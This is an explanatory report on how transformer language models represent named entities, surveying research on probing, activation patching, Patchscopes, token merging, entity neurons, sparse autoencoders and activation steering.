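# Entity representations in transformer language models and their use for activation steering

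## What is an entity representation, and what is activation steering?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To do this, it represents the text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and updates them layer by layer. An *entity representation* is the part of those vectors that encodes which particular thing the text refers to, such as a city, person, company or fictional character. *Activation steering* means changing the vectors while the model runs, usually by adding another vector, to change the output. In a simple experiment that combines the two, a researcher records the vector that a model builds for "Japan" in one prompt, inserts it into a prompt about France, and checks whether the output now fits Japan. This requires full access to the model's internals, so most of the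 research uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

### From a prompt to the next token

A transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, first splits a prompt such as "The capital of France is" into tokens. A common word such as "France" is usually one token, but many names take more. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports four for "Colosseum" in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the Pythia models, 87% of the names in a standard test set took two or more tokens, with a median of three (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025, *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*). By default, Llama and Gemma models also put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a marker with no text of its own, at the start of the input.

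Each token then receives a starting vector, its embedding, from a fixed table. "France" gets the same embedding in every prompt. From here on the vector changes. Each layer adds two updates to it, which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write (leaving out normalisation, and with h here for the vector) as

h_i^ℓ = h_i^(ℓ−1) + a_i^ℓ + m_i^ℓ

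Here h_i^ℓ is the hidden state, or activation, of token i after layer ℓ, a is the output of the layer's attention block, and m is the output of its feed-forward block, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The running sum at one token position is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, information from an early layer can persist until a much later layer uses it.

Attention moves information between positions. Its heads work in parallel, and each one computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the current position. The hidden state at "France" can therefore contain information from "The capital of" but not from "is", which comes later. The MLP transforms the hidden state at each position without access to the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) gives its standard form as W₂σ(W₁h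 + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ compares the hidden state h with a large number of learned patterns, the nonlinear function σ determines how strongly each pattern counts, and W₂ turns the result into a vector to add to the stream.

After the last layer, the unembedding step converts the hidden state at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "Paris" gets the highest probability.

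The model makes its prediction at "is", one position after "France". Any information about France at "is" must therefore come from the earlier position, and it can only get there through attention. When a name spans several tokens, researchers usually record the hidden state at the last one, called the entity position, because it is the only token in the name that can attend to all the others. However, Morand and colleagues found it much easier to recover "France" from its own hidden state than to recover "Mandelbrot", which their tokenizer splits into four pieces, from the hidden state at the final "t".

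### Entity, relation, attribute

In the example, France is the entity, "capital of" is the relation, and Paris is the attribute, the value that answers the question. In work on entity vectors, an "object" is a thing, often an ordinary item such as a cup or a kind of item such as a fruit, and an "object vector" is a vector for that thing. The word has a different meaning in grammar and in work on knowledge bases, which store facts as subject-relation-object triples. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives the example (Miles Davis, plays, trumpet). The trumpet is the object of that triple, but in this report's terms it is the attribute and Miles Davis is the entity.

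### Decoding, patching and steering

There are three ways to support the claim that the hidden state at "France", halfway through the network, represents the country, and each proves something different.

The easiest test for an entity representation is decoding. A researcher records hidden states at "France" and "Japan" in many prompts, trains a small classifier called a probe to tell them apart, and tests it on prompts not used in training. The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding step to a hidden state from an intermediate layer and lists the top-scoring tokens. Success with either method shows that the hidden state contains the information. The identity of a one-token name is easy to decode, because the embeddings of "France" and "Japan" already differ before any layer has run. Recovering "Europe" or "Paris" from the hidden state at "France" would be more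 interesting.

Barez and colleagues stress that a probe can find information that the rest of the network does not use, and that a sufficiently flexible probe can compute a property itself from a hidden state that does not meaningfully encode it. A probe can also fail when the information is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a model trained on Othello moves. Linear probes for "black piece or white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece or your piece" reached 99%. The model did encode the board, but by whose piece was on each square rather than by its colour.

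Activation patching tests use. The source prompt is "The capital of Japan is" and the target prompt is "The capital of France is". The researcher runs the source prompt and saves the hidden state at "Japan" after some layer, then runs the target prompt up to the same layer, overwrites the hidden state at "France",

h_target := h_source

and lets the remaining layers finish. If the output moves from Paris to Tokyo, the later layers do read the country from that state. Replacing the embedding itself would amount to typing "Japan", so success there is trivial. The informative part is how the effect changes as the swap moves to deeper layers.

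A patch isolates only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here are in English and ask for a capital, so the swap cannot locate the parts of the network that handle English or capitals. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make this their main practical warning, along with the point that a result holds only for the kind of prompts tested. They also distinguish sufficiency from necessity. The appearance of Tokyo shows that the inserted state was sufficient, in this prompt, to produce Japan's answer, while the loss of Paris shows that the original state was necessary for France's. Neither conclusion implies the other, and the loss of Paris is easier to produce by accident, since damaging the hidden state would also make Paris less likely.

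Ablation is blunter than patching because it removes information without putting anything specific in its place. A researcher can set the hidden state to zero, set it to its average over a dataset, or remove a single direction w from it, which gives h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. If Paris then becomes less likely, the removed part contributed to the answer. If nothing changes, the part may still have been in use, because networks often hold the same information twice. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a case in which backup components compensated for about 70% of an ablated component's contribution.

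*PatchLens* illustrates how decoding and patching differ. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the logit lens at "Tower" after layer 20 ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. When Lincroft and colleagues patched that hidden state into "The Colosseum is in the city of", the output changed from Rome to Paris. The top decoded token did not predict the patched output because the hidden state made several facts about the tower available, and the second prompt required a city.

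Steering, the third kind of evidence, usually adds to a hidden state instead of replacing it:

h := h + αv

Besides v, the experimenter chooses the layer, the position or positions, and the strength α. In the running example, the simplest v is the hidden state at "Japan" minus the hidden state at "France", though researchers also build such vectors from averages over many prompts. Adding this v at "France" in the original prompt with α = 1 gives exactly the hidden state at "Japan", the same result as replacement. With α = 0.5, however, the result is halfway between the two states, and possibly one that no real prompt would produce. The two operations also differ if the target prompt is changed to "The currency of France is". Replacement then brings in everything the source state contained, including any trace of the question about capitals, while addition keeps the target's own state and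 shifts it by the difference.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, used this kind of addition to change the topic of a model's output. They added a vector for "weddings" at different layers of GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The vector worked even at the first layer. It worked best at layer 6, where more than 90% of outputs contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering, and its effect weakened at later layers. A topic test like this is easier to pass than a test of an entity vector. A model could pass a topic test for Japan by rambling about the country, but an entity vector for Japan has to produce "Tokyo" when the question is about the capital and "yen" when it is about the currency.

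A successful steering experiment shows that an intervention changes the output, but not that the model ordinarily uses the steered direction to produce that output. Barez and colleagues point out that an added vector can affect several features at once, or produce the desired output through a pathway the model does not normally use. These problems should be less likely with a vector taken from real hidden states and added at modest strength than with an arbitrary vector added at high strength, but they can still occur.

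### Why one vector might work in many prompts

The architecture doesn't guarantee that a vector recorded in one prompt will mean the same thing in another. Researchers usually expect it to because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction φ in the space of hidden states. If so, the projection φᵀh measures how strongly the concept is present in a hidden state h, and adding a positive multiple of φ to h makes the model behave as if the concept were more strongly present. The weak version of the hypothesis covers only some features, while the strong version covers all of them, so that a hidden state is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, h ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ.

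For entities the attraction is easy to write down. Suppose the hidden state at a name is roughly the sum of a part for the entity and a part for the prompt:

h(entity, prompt) ≈ u(entity) + c(prompt)

If the model's state for a country is the sum of u, which depends only on the country, and c, which depends only on the question, then subtracting the state for France from the state for Japan in the same prompt cancels c and leaves u(Japan) − u(France). Adding this difference to the state for France should turn it into the state for Japan in any prompt. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) warn that if representations are not linear, changing one attribute may alter others, and settings that work for one problem may not work for the next.

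The evidence favours the weak version of the hypothesis. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B. The survey by Lee and colleagues also reports that in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map takes the hidden state of a country to that of its capital reasonably well, but no good linear map takes a company to its CEO. The difference tracks how often the two names occur together in the training data. This result concerns relations between entities and doesn't settle whether an entity's identity, such as that of France, is itself a direction. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis can be tested only for one feature at a time, in a stated model, at a stated location and on stated data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats it as a family of hypotheses. *Understanding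 Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can drift from layer to layer, so a vector recorded at layer 10 may have little effect at layer 20.

The idea of arithmetic on meanings is older than the transformer. Word2vec and similar methods gave each word a single static vector. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, repeat the finding that king − man + woman lands closest to queen, and *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) reports that Madrid − Spain + France is closest to Paris. These results made the method look somewhat better than it was. Mikolov and colleagues excluded the input words from the search and left out names of more than one token, such as New York, and GloVe, a rival set of word vectors, fell from a reported 75% accuracy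 on analogies to under 30% on a larger test. Later models such as ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 replaced the static vector with a contextual one. *Dynamic Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2020) explains that a contextual vector belongs to a single occurrence of a word and depends on the text around it, which in GPT-style models means the text before it. This was a large change. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that a static vector could explain on average less than 5% of the variation in a word's contextual vectors, after correcting for the tendency of all the vectors to point in similar directions.

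That figure covers words in general and may overstate the problem for names, because the variation could be mostly irrelevant to which country a model is dealing with. Still, it casts doubt on the sum above. The hidden state at "France" in "The capital of France is" may contain something that depends on the combination of France and the prompt, such as an early tendency towards the answer "Paris", and subtraction would not remove it. A single changed answer cannot show how large that part is. *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the effect of a transferred change with the effect of actually replacing the name in the target question. In most of its tests, the transfer reproduces only part of the effect of replacing the name.

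## How do the early layers turn a name into an entity?

A one-token name such as "France" can be identified from its embedding alone, but most names cannot. "Mandelbrot" is split into four tokens (Mand-el-bro-t), and the final "t" has the same embedding as it does anywhere else, so the early layers have to combine the four tokens before later layers can retrieve anything about the mathematician. Names also don't correspond one-to-one with entities. "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" refer to the same rugby team, while "Georgia" can refer to a country or an American state. A good entity representation would be nearly the same for the team's two names and clearly different for the two Georgias.

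### Patchscopes: a name resolving layer by layer

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, made this process visible by having a model describe its own hidden states. Their source prompt is just the name "Diana, Princess of Wales", and they record the hidden state at "Wales" after each layer. The target prompt is a list of names with short descriptions, in the style of "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and it ends with a placeholder, "x". They overwrite the hidden state at "x" with the one from "Wales" and let the model continue. Since every earlier name in the list has a description after it, the model writes one for the vector it has just received. In Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on Llama, the descriptions change like this:

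| Layer | What the model describes |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title for female sovereigns and queens consort |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles |

"Diana" does not appear in the target prompt, so the second run can get the first name only from the state at "Wales". The table therefore shows roughly when that state takes in each part of the name, starting with the nearest words. For "Alexander the Great", the descriptions similarly start with Great Britain, move to the Great Depression, and only then reach Alexander. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, noticed this reverse order in other names too, and report that a 40-layer model typically resolves an entity before layer 20.

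The table does not show at which layer the vector first contains biographical facts, because the layers that run after the patch can add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out. The layer-6 description gives Diana's dates and mentions her humanitarian work, but the vector may have contained only enough to identify her, and the model may have supplied the rest from its parameters during the second run.

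They repeated the test with the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities in PopQA, a set of questions about entities, and scored each description by its overlap with Wikipedia's. In the Vicuna models, the scores rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, and rare entities scored much lower than popular ones. The fall may be an artefact, because a patch at layer 9, for example, leaves the states of the original "x" in the layers below unchanged, and the model can still attend to them when it generates the next words.

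"Patchscopes" is the name for the whole family of such tests. In general form, the researcher sets

h̄_(i*)^(ℓ*) ← f(h_i^ℓ)

where h_i^ℓ is the recorded state, h̄ is the state it replaces at position i* and layer ℓ* of the target prompt, and f is an optional transformation, usually none. The logit lens is the special case in which the state goes straight to the last layer. A different target prompt asks for a different kind of information. To find out whether a state contains a country's largest city, for example, the researcher patches it into "The largest city in x". With GPT-J (6 billion parameters), prompts of this kind beat trained probes on six of twelve attributes, such as currencies (51% against 18%) and company CEOs (48% against 5%). The comparison flatters the prompts, however. Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens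 for at least one choice of target layer, while the probe had a single guess.

### How the pieces merge

Only attention can move information from the position of "Diana" to the position of "Wales". In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the token at a position and the tokens just before it from that position's hidden state. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy drops sharply in the early layers, for both "Star" and "Wars". The same drop occurs at the last token of ordinary words that the tokenizer splits, such as "northeastern" (n-ort-he-astern), but not at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues concluded that the model overwrites the separate tokens with a representation of the whole unit.

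Feucht and colleagues then tried to use the drop to list all the units in a model's "implicit vocabulary", but recovered less than 2% of the multi-token words in their text samples. Erasure seems to be real on average but unreliable for detecting any particular name. They also note that they studied only known entities, so it is unclear what happens with invented towns or people who are not famous.

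In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) proposed a fuller account, in which attention gathers the pieces at the last token and the MLPs then retrieve the word from an "inner lexicon". In Llama2-7B, the last token of a two-token word attends strongly to the first piece in the first two or three layers, after which the attention weight falls by up to 90%. To check what the merged state contains, they used a Patchscope, prompting the model to repeat a word twice with the hidden state in place of the word. With states from layers 5–7, the model wrote out the complete multi-token word in 64% of cases. It failed at every layer for 22.6% of the words.

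Their evidence for the MLPs comes from ablation. They split words that normally form one token ("eat" and "ing") and looked for the MLP updates at the second piece that decoded to the whole word. Removing those updates, which occur in only about 5% of layers, cut recovery of the word from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random updates did almost nothing. They also split country names and asked for the capital. Llama2-7B answered 88% correctly with no updates removed, 74% with random updates removed, and 41% with the updates that carried the country's name removed. The gap between 74% and 41% shows that the merged name matters for answering a question as well as for decoding the word.

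The most precise causal evidence comes from Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They also split one-token words, which lets them compare the state at the last piece with the state for the intact word. The pieces merge better for some words than for others. At layer 30 of 32 in Llama2-7B, the cosine similarity between the two states is 0.91 for "po-or" but only 0.48 for "err-or". When a merge fails, the model's output can change too. After "advance-d", its predictions include "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

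Busigin and Pinter then paired splits that share one piece. "po-or" and "err-or" have the same last token, so any difference at that token must have come through attention. They copied the output of the layer-1 attention block (the second layer, counting from zero) from the successful word into the failed one. Across about 6,400 pairs, this closed 53% of the gap to the successful word's representation. For pairs that share their first piece instead, such as "folder" and "food" after "fo", copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the layer-1 MLP output closed 53%. So attention brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there.

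Words split into more pieces need more layers. A patch of the full hidden state closes 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words, with the middle pieces passing information along. The same two steps appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but the depth varied with how the model encodes word order, so a layer number from one model is a poor guide to another. Models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama, needed one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, such as GPT-2, needed five to ten.

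Researchers disagree about what the MLP does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving a stored word, although they allow that several vectors may contribute. Busigin and Pinter argue that it composes the word continuously, because similarity to the intact word rises smoothly, from 0.78 to 0.95, as they scale the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength. This argument isn't very convincing, because the similarity would probably also rise smoothly if the MLP retrieved a stored vector and the researchers scaled that.

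More importantly, Busigin and Pinter could study only words that have a one-token form. "Mandelbrot" doesn't have one, so their method excludes the names for which merging matters most. The erasure results make it plausible that names go through the same process, but they are less direct evidence.

To merge the tokens of a name, the model also needs some information about where the name starts and ends. Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (*ToMMeR*, 2025) recovered this information from layer 6 of Llama-3.2-1B with a 274,000-parameter probe. The probe found 93% of the labelled entity mentions across 13 English benchmarks, but only 41% of mentions in Chinese text. It also flagged many phrases that the English benchmarks leave unlabelled, though GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, accepted over 90% of a sample of its predictions.

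### Does the last token contain the whole name?

Recording only the entity position assumes that the last token's state stands for the whole name. Morand and colleagues tested the assumption by asking a model to spell the name out from that one state. They took names in sentences from CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for recognising names, and recorded the state z at the last token after layer ℓ. They then fed z back in at the bottom of the network, in place of an ordinary embedding, along with a second vector θ that serves as the instruction "write out this name". They call θ a task vector. It contains nothing about any particular entity, and it is the only thing that training changes:

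θ_ℓ = argmax_θ Σ log P(name | z_ℓ, θ)

Each layer gets its own θ, and a name counts as recovered only if every token matches. The models were Pythia, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and Phi-1.5, Phi-2 and Phi-3.

The best of them recovered up to about 65% of names from the hidden state alone. Middle layers worked best, and larger models generally did better. Morand and colleagues then let the model see the original sentence too, so it could copy the name from the text. With the sentence available, Phi-2 recovered 93% of names using states from layer 20.

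As a control, Morand and colleagues trained new task vectors to recover random three-token stretches of text, each ending at the end of a word. Phi-2 recovered 9% of them without the sentence and at most 19% with it. So the model has no general ability to list the tokens that led up to a hidden state, and it can't reliably copy three tokens even when they are in its context. The control supports the claim that the model treats familiar units differently from arbitrary ones. Morand and colleagues take the result as evidence of mechanisms specific to entities, which is a slightly narrower claim, but Kaplan and colleagues recovered multi-token words in general at a rate similar to that for names. A fairer test of whether names are special would use common phrases that aren't names.

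A model's ability to reconstruct a name depends more on how often the name occurs than on how long it is. Morand and colleagues counted each name's occurrences in the Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models, and found that the models reconstruct very frequent names regardless of their number of tokens. Their poster describes common names as almost part of the vocabulary. This helps explain how a model can write "Star Wars" from the state at "Wars" even after token erasure, when probes can no longer find "Star" there. If the model has learned to spell the film's title, the state only needs to identify the film, just as a state that identifies France is enough to produce "Paris". The model has no learned spelling for a rare name.

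A later experiment with Phi-2 provides a baseline for the 65% figure. The model recovers 33% of names from the embedding of the last token alone, before any layer has run. Some of these names have only one token, and for others the last token is presumably enough to identify the name. The layers therefore raise recovery from 33% to about 64%, a substantial gain but a smaller one than the 65% figure suggests on its own.

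From "Rangoon", Phi-2 wrote "Yangon", which is the same city, and from "Major" it wrote "John Major". Exact match counts both as errors, although the model probably had the right entity and only the wrong name. "Ole Einar Bjorndalen" became "Bjorn Dæhlie", another Norwegian skier, so there the model had kept only the general type of person. "Guenther Huber" became "Peter Huber", and "IGLS" became "GLIS". A single score doesn't distinguish between a wrong name and a wrong entity, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to insert "Bjorndalen" into another prompt.

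Morand and colleagues conclude that models generally don't store the whole name at its last token, even though a single vector has room for almost any name of reasonable length. They showed that there is room by training a vector, starting from noise, until the model could write the name from it. Models apparently leave rare names incomplete because attention can retrieve the spelling from the text when it is needed.

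They also say the result challenges the idea that the last token captures the entity's full meaning, which doesn't clearly follow from an experiment that measures spelling. A hidden state could identify a person well enough to answer questions about them without containing every letter of their surname. The jump to 93% is also weak evidence about the state itself, because in that condition the state only has to point to the right words in the sentence. The last token is probably a good source for common names and a risky one for rare names.

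Morand and colleagues tried two alternative vectors in Phi-2, and both improved spelling. One was the average of the states at all the name's tokens. The other was a "cleaned" state, Wz + b, with W and b trained to make the name easier to recover. Even a plain average of the embeddings gave 51%, although averaging discards token order, and the model turned "ITALY" into "YALIT".

A test of meaning gave the opposite ranking. Here they trained a linear map from the state of one entity to the state of a related one,

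W z_subject + b ≈ z_object

for instance from a landmark to its country, using 50 examples of facts that the model could already recall. They then spelled out the result with the task vector. With ordinary last-token states this produced the right country in 74% of held-out cases. Averaged and cleaned states did worse, so a vector that makes a name easier to write can contain less about the thing named.

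The same method works at any token, including tokens that aren't part of a name. Morand and colleagues call this use the Entity Lens, and it extends the logit lens from single tokens to complete names. They applied it to the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark" in Phi-2. At "Lights", it produces "City of Lights" after layer 6, "Paris, the City of Light" after layer 11 and "Paris" after layer 26. At "landmark", it produces "Eiffel Tower" after the last layer.

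The lens produces a name even when there is none to find. At the embedding of "The", for example, it gives "U.S. News & World Report". In "Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot meet, the latter tells", the version of the lens that is also given the text produces "Mandelbrot" at "latter", which Morand and colleagues present as a sign that Phi-2 links the two. But it already does so at the embedding layer, where the state for "latter" contains nothing from the rest of the sentence, and it gives "Mandelbrot" at the comma as well. The link must come from the second pass over the text, so the example shows little about the hidden state being examined.

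### Several names for one thing, several things for one name

Spelling tests can't show whether "Rangoon" and "Yangon" have similar hidden states. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, treat this as a clustering problem. Suppose C is the set of all mentions of Joe Biden in a collection of sentences, and K is the cluster of hidden states around their average. Then

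purity = |K ∩ C| / |K|
inverse purity = |K ∩ C| / |C|

Purity falls when Biden's cluster includes mentions of other people, and inverse purity falls when it leaves out some mentions of Biden. An F1 score combines the two and reaches 1 only when the cluster contains every mention of Biden and nothing else.

The study used about 160,000 sentences and five models: GPT-2, Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. It measured the difficulty of ambiguous names by the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of a name's uses that refer to entity i. "Oxford" scores high because it refers about equally often to the city and the university. For entities with several names, difficulty was measured by how different the spellings are. The study then plotted F1 against difficulty and took the area under the curve.

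The models scored about 0.8–0.9 on ambiguous names and 0.66–0.8 on varied ones, well above static word vectors. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because one averages over names and the other over entities. In Llama-2 7B, the score rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8 for ambiguous names, and from 0.30 to 0.81 for varied names. The two Georgias, mixed together at layer 0, are clearly separate by layer 8. Across the models, separation peaked about a fifth of the way through the network, and for varied names in Llama-2 7B it was worse at layers 16 and 32. Sakata and colleagues suggest that preparation for the next word begins to interfere.

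All of these scores come from 20 dimensions, while a full Llama-2 7B hidden state has 4,096. The reduction was necessary because even random vectors get nearly perfect scores in very high dimensions. But it used linear discriminant analysis, which picks the dimensions that best separate the labelled entities. The scores therefore don't show that two mentions of Biden are close together in the full hidden state. A researcher who copies the full vector also copies the thousands of dimensions that this test leaves out.

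Models still have difficulty linking very different names for the same thing. The Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia has also played as "Taugrés", and Llama-2 7B's F1 score in cases like this was about 0.5. The model's answers also become less consistent. When Sakata and colleagues gave it prompts such as "[X] was founded in" with different names for the same organisation, the most common answer accounted for 71% of responses if the names were similar and 39% if they were very different. Confused representations could cause this, but so could too little training data containing the rarer name. Models may handle famous entities better. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found that the same early neuron in Qwen2.5-7B responds to most spellings of "Barack Obama", with similar results for acronyms and translations of other names, though their evidence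 from other models is weaker.

To test whether the model can use the separation, Sakata and colleagues patched the state of a name into the position of X in questions for Llama-2 13B such as "Does X refer to San Diego or San Francisco?" Over about 7,800 entities, the model chose correctly up to 74% of the time, against 50% by chance, with the best result at layer 4. Accuracy was somewhat higher for entities with better-separated clusters, but the correlation was only 0.18, so the clustering score is a poor predictor of whether the model will identify a given entity after patching.

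They fed every sentence to the model twice and recorded the hidden state at the name in the second copy, where attention could reach the words that follow the name in the first. This matters for anyone who extracts such vectors, because an ordinary prompt contains the sentence only once. In "Georgia borders Florida", the model computes the hidden state at "Georgia" without access to "Florida", the only word that settles which Georgia is meant.

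## Is an entity held in single neurons, directions or subspaces?

The hidden state at "Georgia" in Llama-2 7B is a list of 4,096 numbers, and most of the experiments above copy or decode the whole list. Changing only the entity, or only one fact about it, requires knowing which part of the hidden state to change. An entity might correspond to a single MLP neuron, to a single direction in the space of hidden states, or to a subspace, which contains every vector that can be made by scaling and adding a chosen set of directions.

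The evidence suggests that models use all three, for different purposes. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single neuron in an early layer is often enough to make the model treat a placeholder as a famous entity, by adding a direction to the residual stream. Individual facts about an entity, such as a city's country or language, seem to occupy subspaces with dozens to thousands of dimensions, and researchers have only partly succeeded in separating them.

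### Entity cells

Yona and colleagues looked for MLP neurons that respond to one particular entity. They call them entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a much-debated idea in neuroscience that a single brain cell might stand for a single person. They gave models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded the activation of every neuron at the last token of the name. Since some neurons are much more active than others in general, they converted each activation to z, its distance in standard deviations from that neuron's average over 399 generic prompts. Each neuron then gets a stability score for each entity,

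S = (mean z)² / (std z)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the prompts about that entity. A neuron scores high if it responds strongly to the name and by about the same amount whatever the prompt asks. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate entity cell.

Yona and colleagues did this for 200 popular entities from PopQA in seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0–5, although the search covered all 28 layers. Other models merge the pieces of a name in about the same layers. The score is weak evidence on its own, so much depends on the causal tests. They report using only two prompts per entity, so a neuron can rank highly partly because its two activations happen to be nearly equal, and the search covers about half a million neurons. The formula also doesn't penalize neurons that respond to other entities.

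One of these tests multiplied the neuron's activation by a negative number and checked whether the model could still recall facts about the entity. For the Obama neuron, in layer 2, a factor of −3 reduced recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall for Trump fell only from 1.0 to 0.996. Across all 200 entities, 131 of the top neurons passed this test, meaning that the model lost much of its recall of facts about the entity without breaking down in general. The pass rate was higher for places (56 of 82) than for people (26 of 48).

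Yona and colleagues describe this as evidence that the neurons are necessary, but a factor of −3 makes the neuron subtract three times what it normally adds. That could suppress Obama even if other neurons carried most of the information. A factor of zero, which only switches the neuron off, is a fairer test of necessity. The stable result for Trump rules out general damage.

The other test puts the entity into a prompt that doesn't name it. Yona and colleagues replaced the name with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the hidden state at X to a mean-entity vector, an average over many entities. They then set the chosen neuron to

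m + α(v − m)

where m is its value in the average, v is its usual value for the entity, and α is a strength between 1 and 200. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. On the 109 questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer with the real name in place, the right neuron produced a correct answer 63.3% of the time. The mean-entity vector alone managed 1.8%, and so did a neuron belonging to a different entity. Adding more neurons barely helped.

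This is an impressive result for one neuron, but the set-up makes success easier. The mean-entity vector already represents X as an entity, so the neuron only needs to specify which one. Yona and colleagues also picked the best of nine strengths for each entity, which they admit may be optimistic. A top-five criterion is also easy to meet through association. If the Obama neuron made every Obama-related word more likely, "Michelle" could reach the top five without the model using the question.

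The neurons also matter less in most other models. Instruction tuning hardly affects them, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. Results vary more across other model families. In the table below, an entity passes injection if up to five neurons restore at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and clearly beat the controls.

| Model | Passed the negation test (of 200) | Of these, passed injection |
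|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

For neurons that reach the injection test, results in OLMo are about as good as in Qwen, but negating a neuron in OLMo also harms recall of the control entity. In Llama and Mistral, a single neuron is rarely enough to make the model recall an entity.

It is also unclear whether the neurons respond to entities or to words. In the list of all 200 cells, some entities whose names end in the same word share a neuron: Japan and the Empire of Japan, Troy and Helen of Troy, and Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. New York and New York City end in different words and have different neurons, as do Jesus and "Jesus in Islam". This suggests that the neurons respond to the last word of a name. But the Paris neuron also responds to the city's name in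 other scripts, which a detector for one token couldn't do. Plausibly, these neurons respond to the meaning of a word, much like entries in the "inner lexicon" that Kaplan and colleagues proposed. The meaning of the last word is enough to identify Obama, but it doesn't distinguish Helen of Troy from the city.

### Directions and sparse autoencoders

A neuron affects later layers only through the vector it writes, so a model with an Obama neuron also has an Obama direction. The direction can also exist without such a neuron, because many neurons could each write a little of it. A search over single neurons would then miss it.

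A sparse autoencoder looks for directions regardless of which neurons write them. Its encoder turns a hidden state h into a much longer list of feature activations f, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

f = ReLU(W_E h + b_E)
ĥ = W_D f + b_D

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most of the activations at zero. Each feature has its own column in W_D, which is a direction, so the hidden state becomes a weighted sum of a few directions. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. Researchers work out what a feature stands for afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

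The best-known entity feature is one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and amplifying it made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This shows that a single direction can represent a single entity, but not that every entity has its own direction.

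Later evaluations give reasons for doubt. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared over 200 autoencoders of seven designs, mostly on Gemma-2-2B. They point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature at a time could reconstruct hidden states perfectly by keeping a separate feature for every state, and still explain nothing. So a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge may partly reflect how many features the autoencoder has and how often the bridge came up in training. Their largest autoencoders had 65,000 features for everything in the model's hidden state, too few to give every person, town and film in the model's training data its own feature.

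Larger dictionaries also cause feature splitting, where one broad feature splits into several narrow ones. A related problem is feature absorption. When one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", the autoencoder can represent a pig with one active feature instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammal except pigs". With entities, this could produce a feature for Paris and another that seems to represent French cities but doesn't activate on Paris. A researcher who used the second feature to find or remove French cities would miss Paris.

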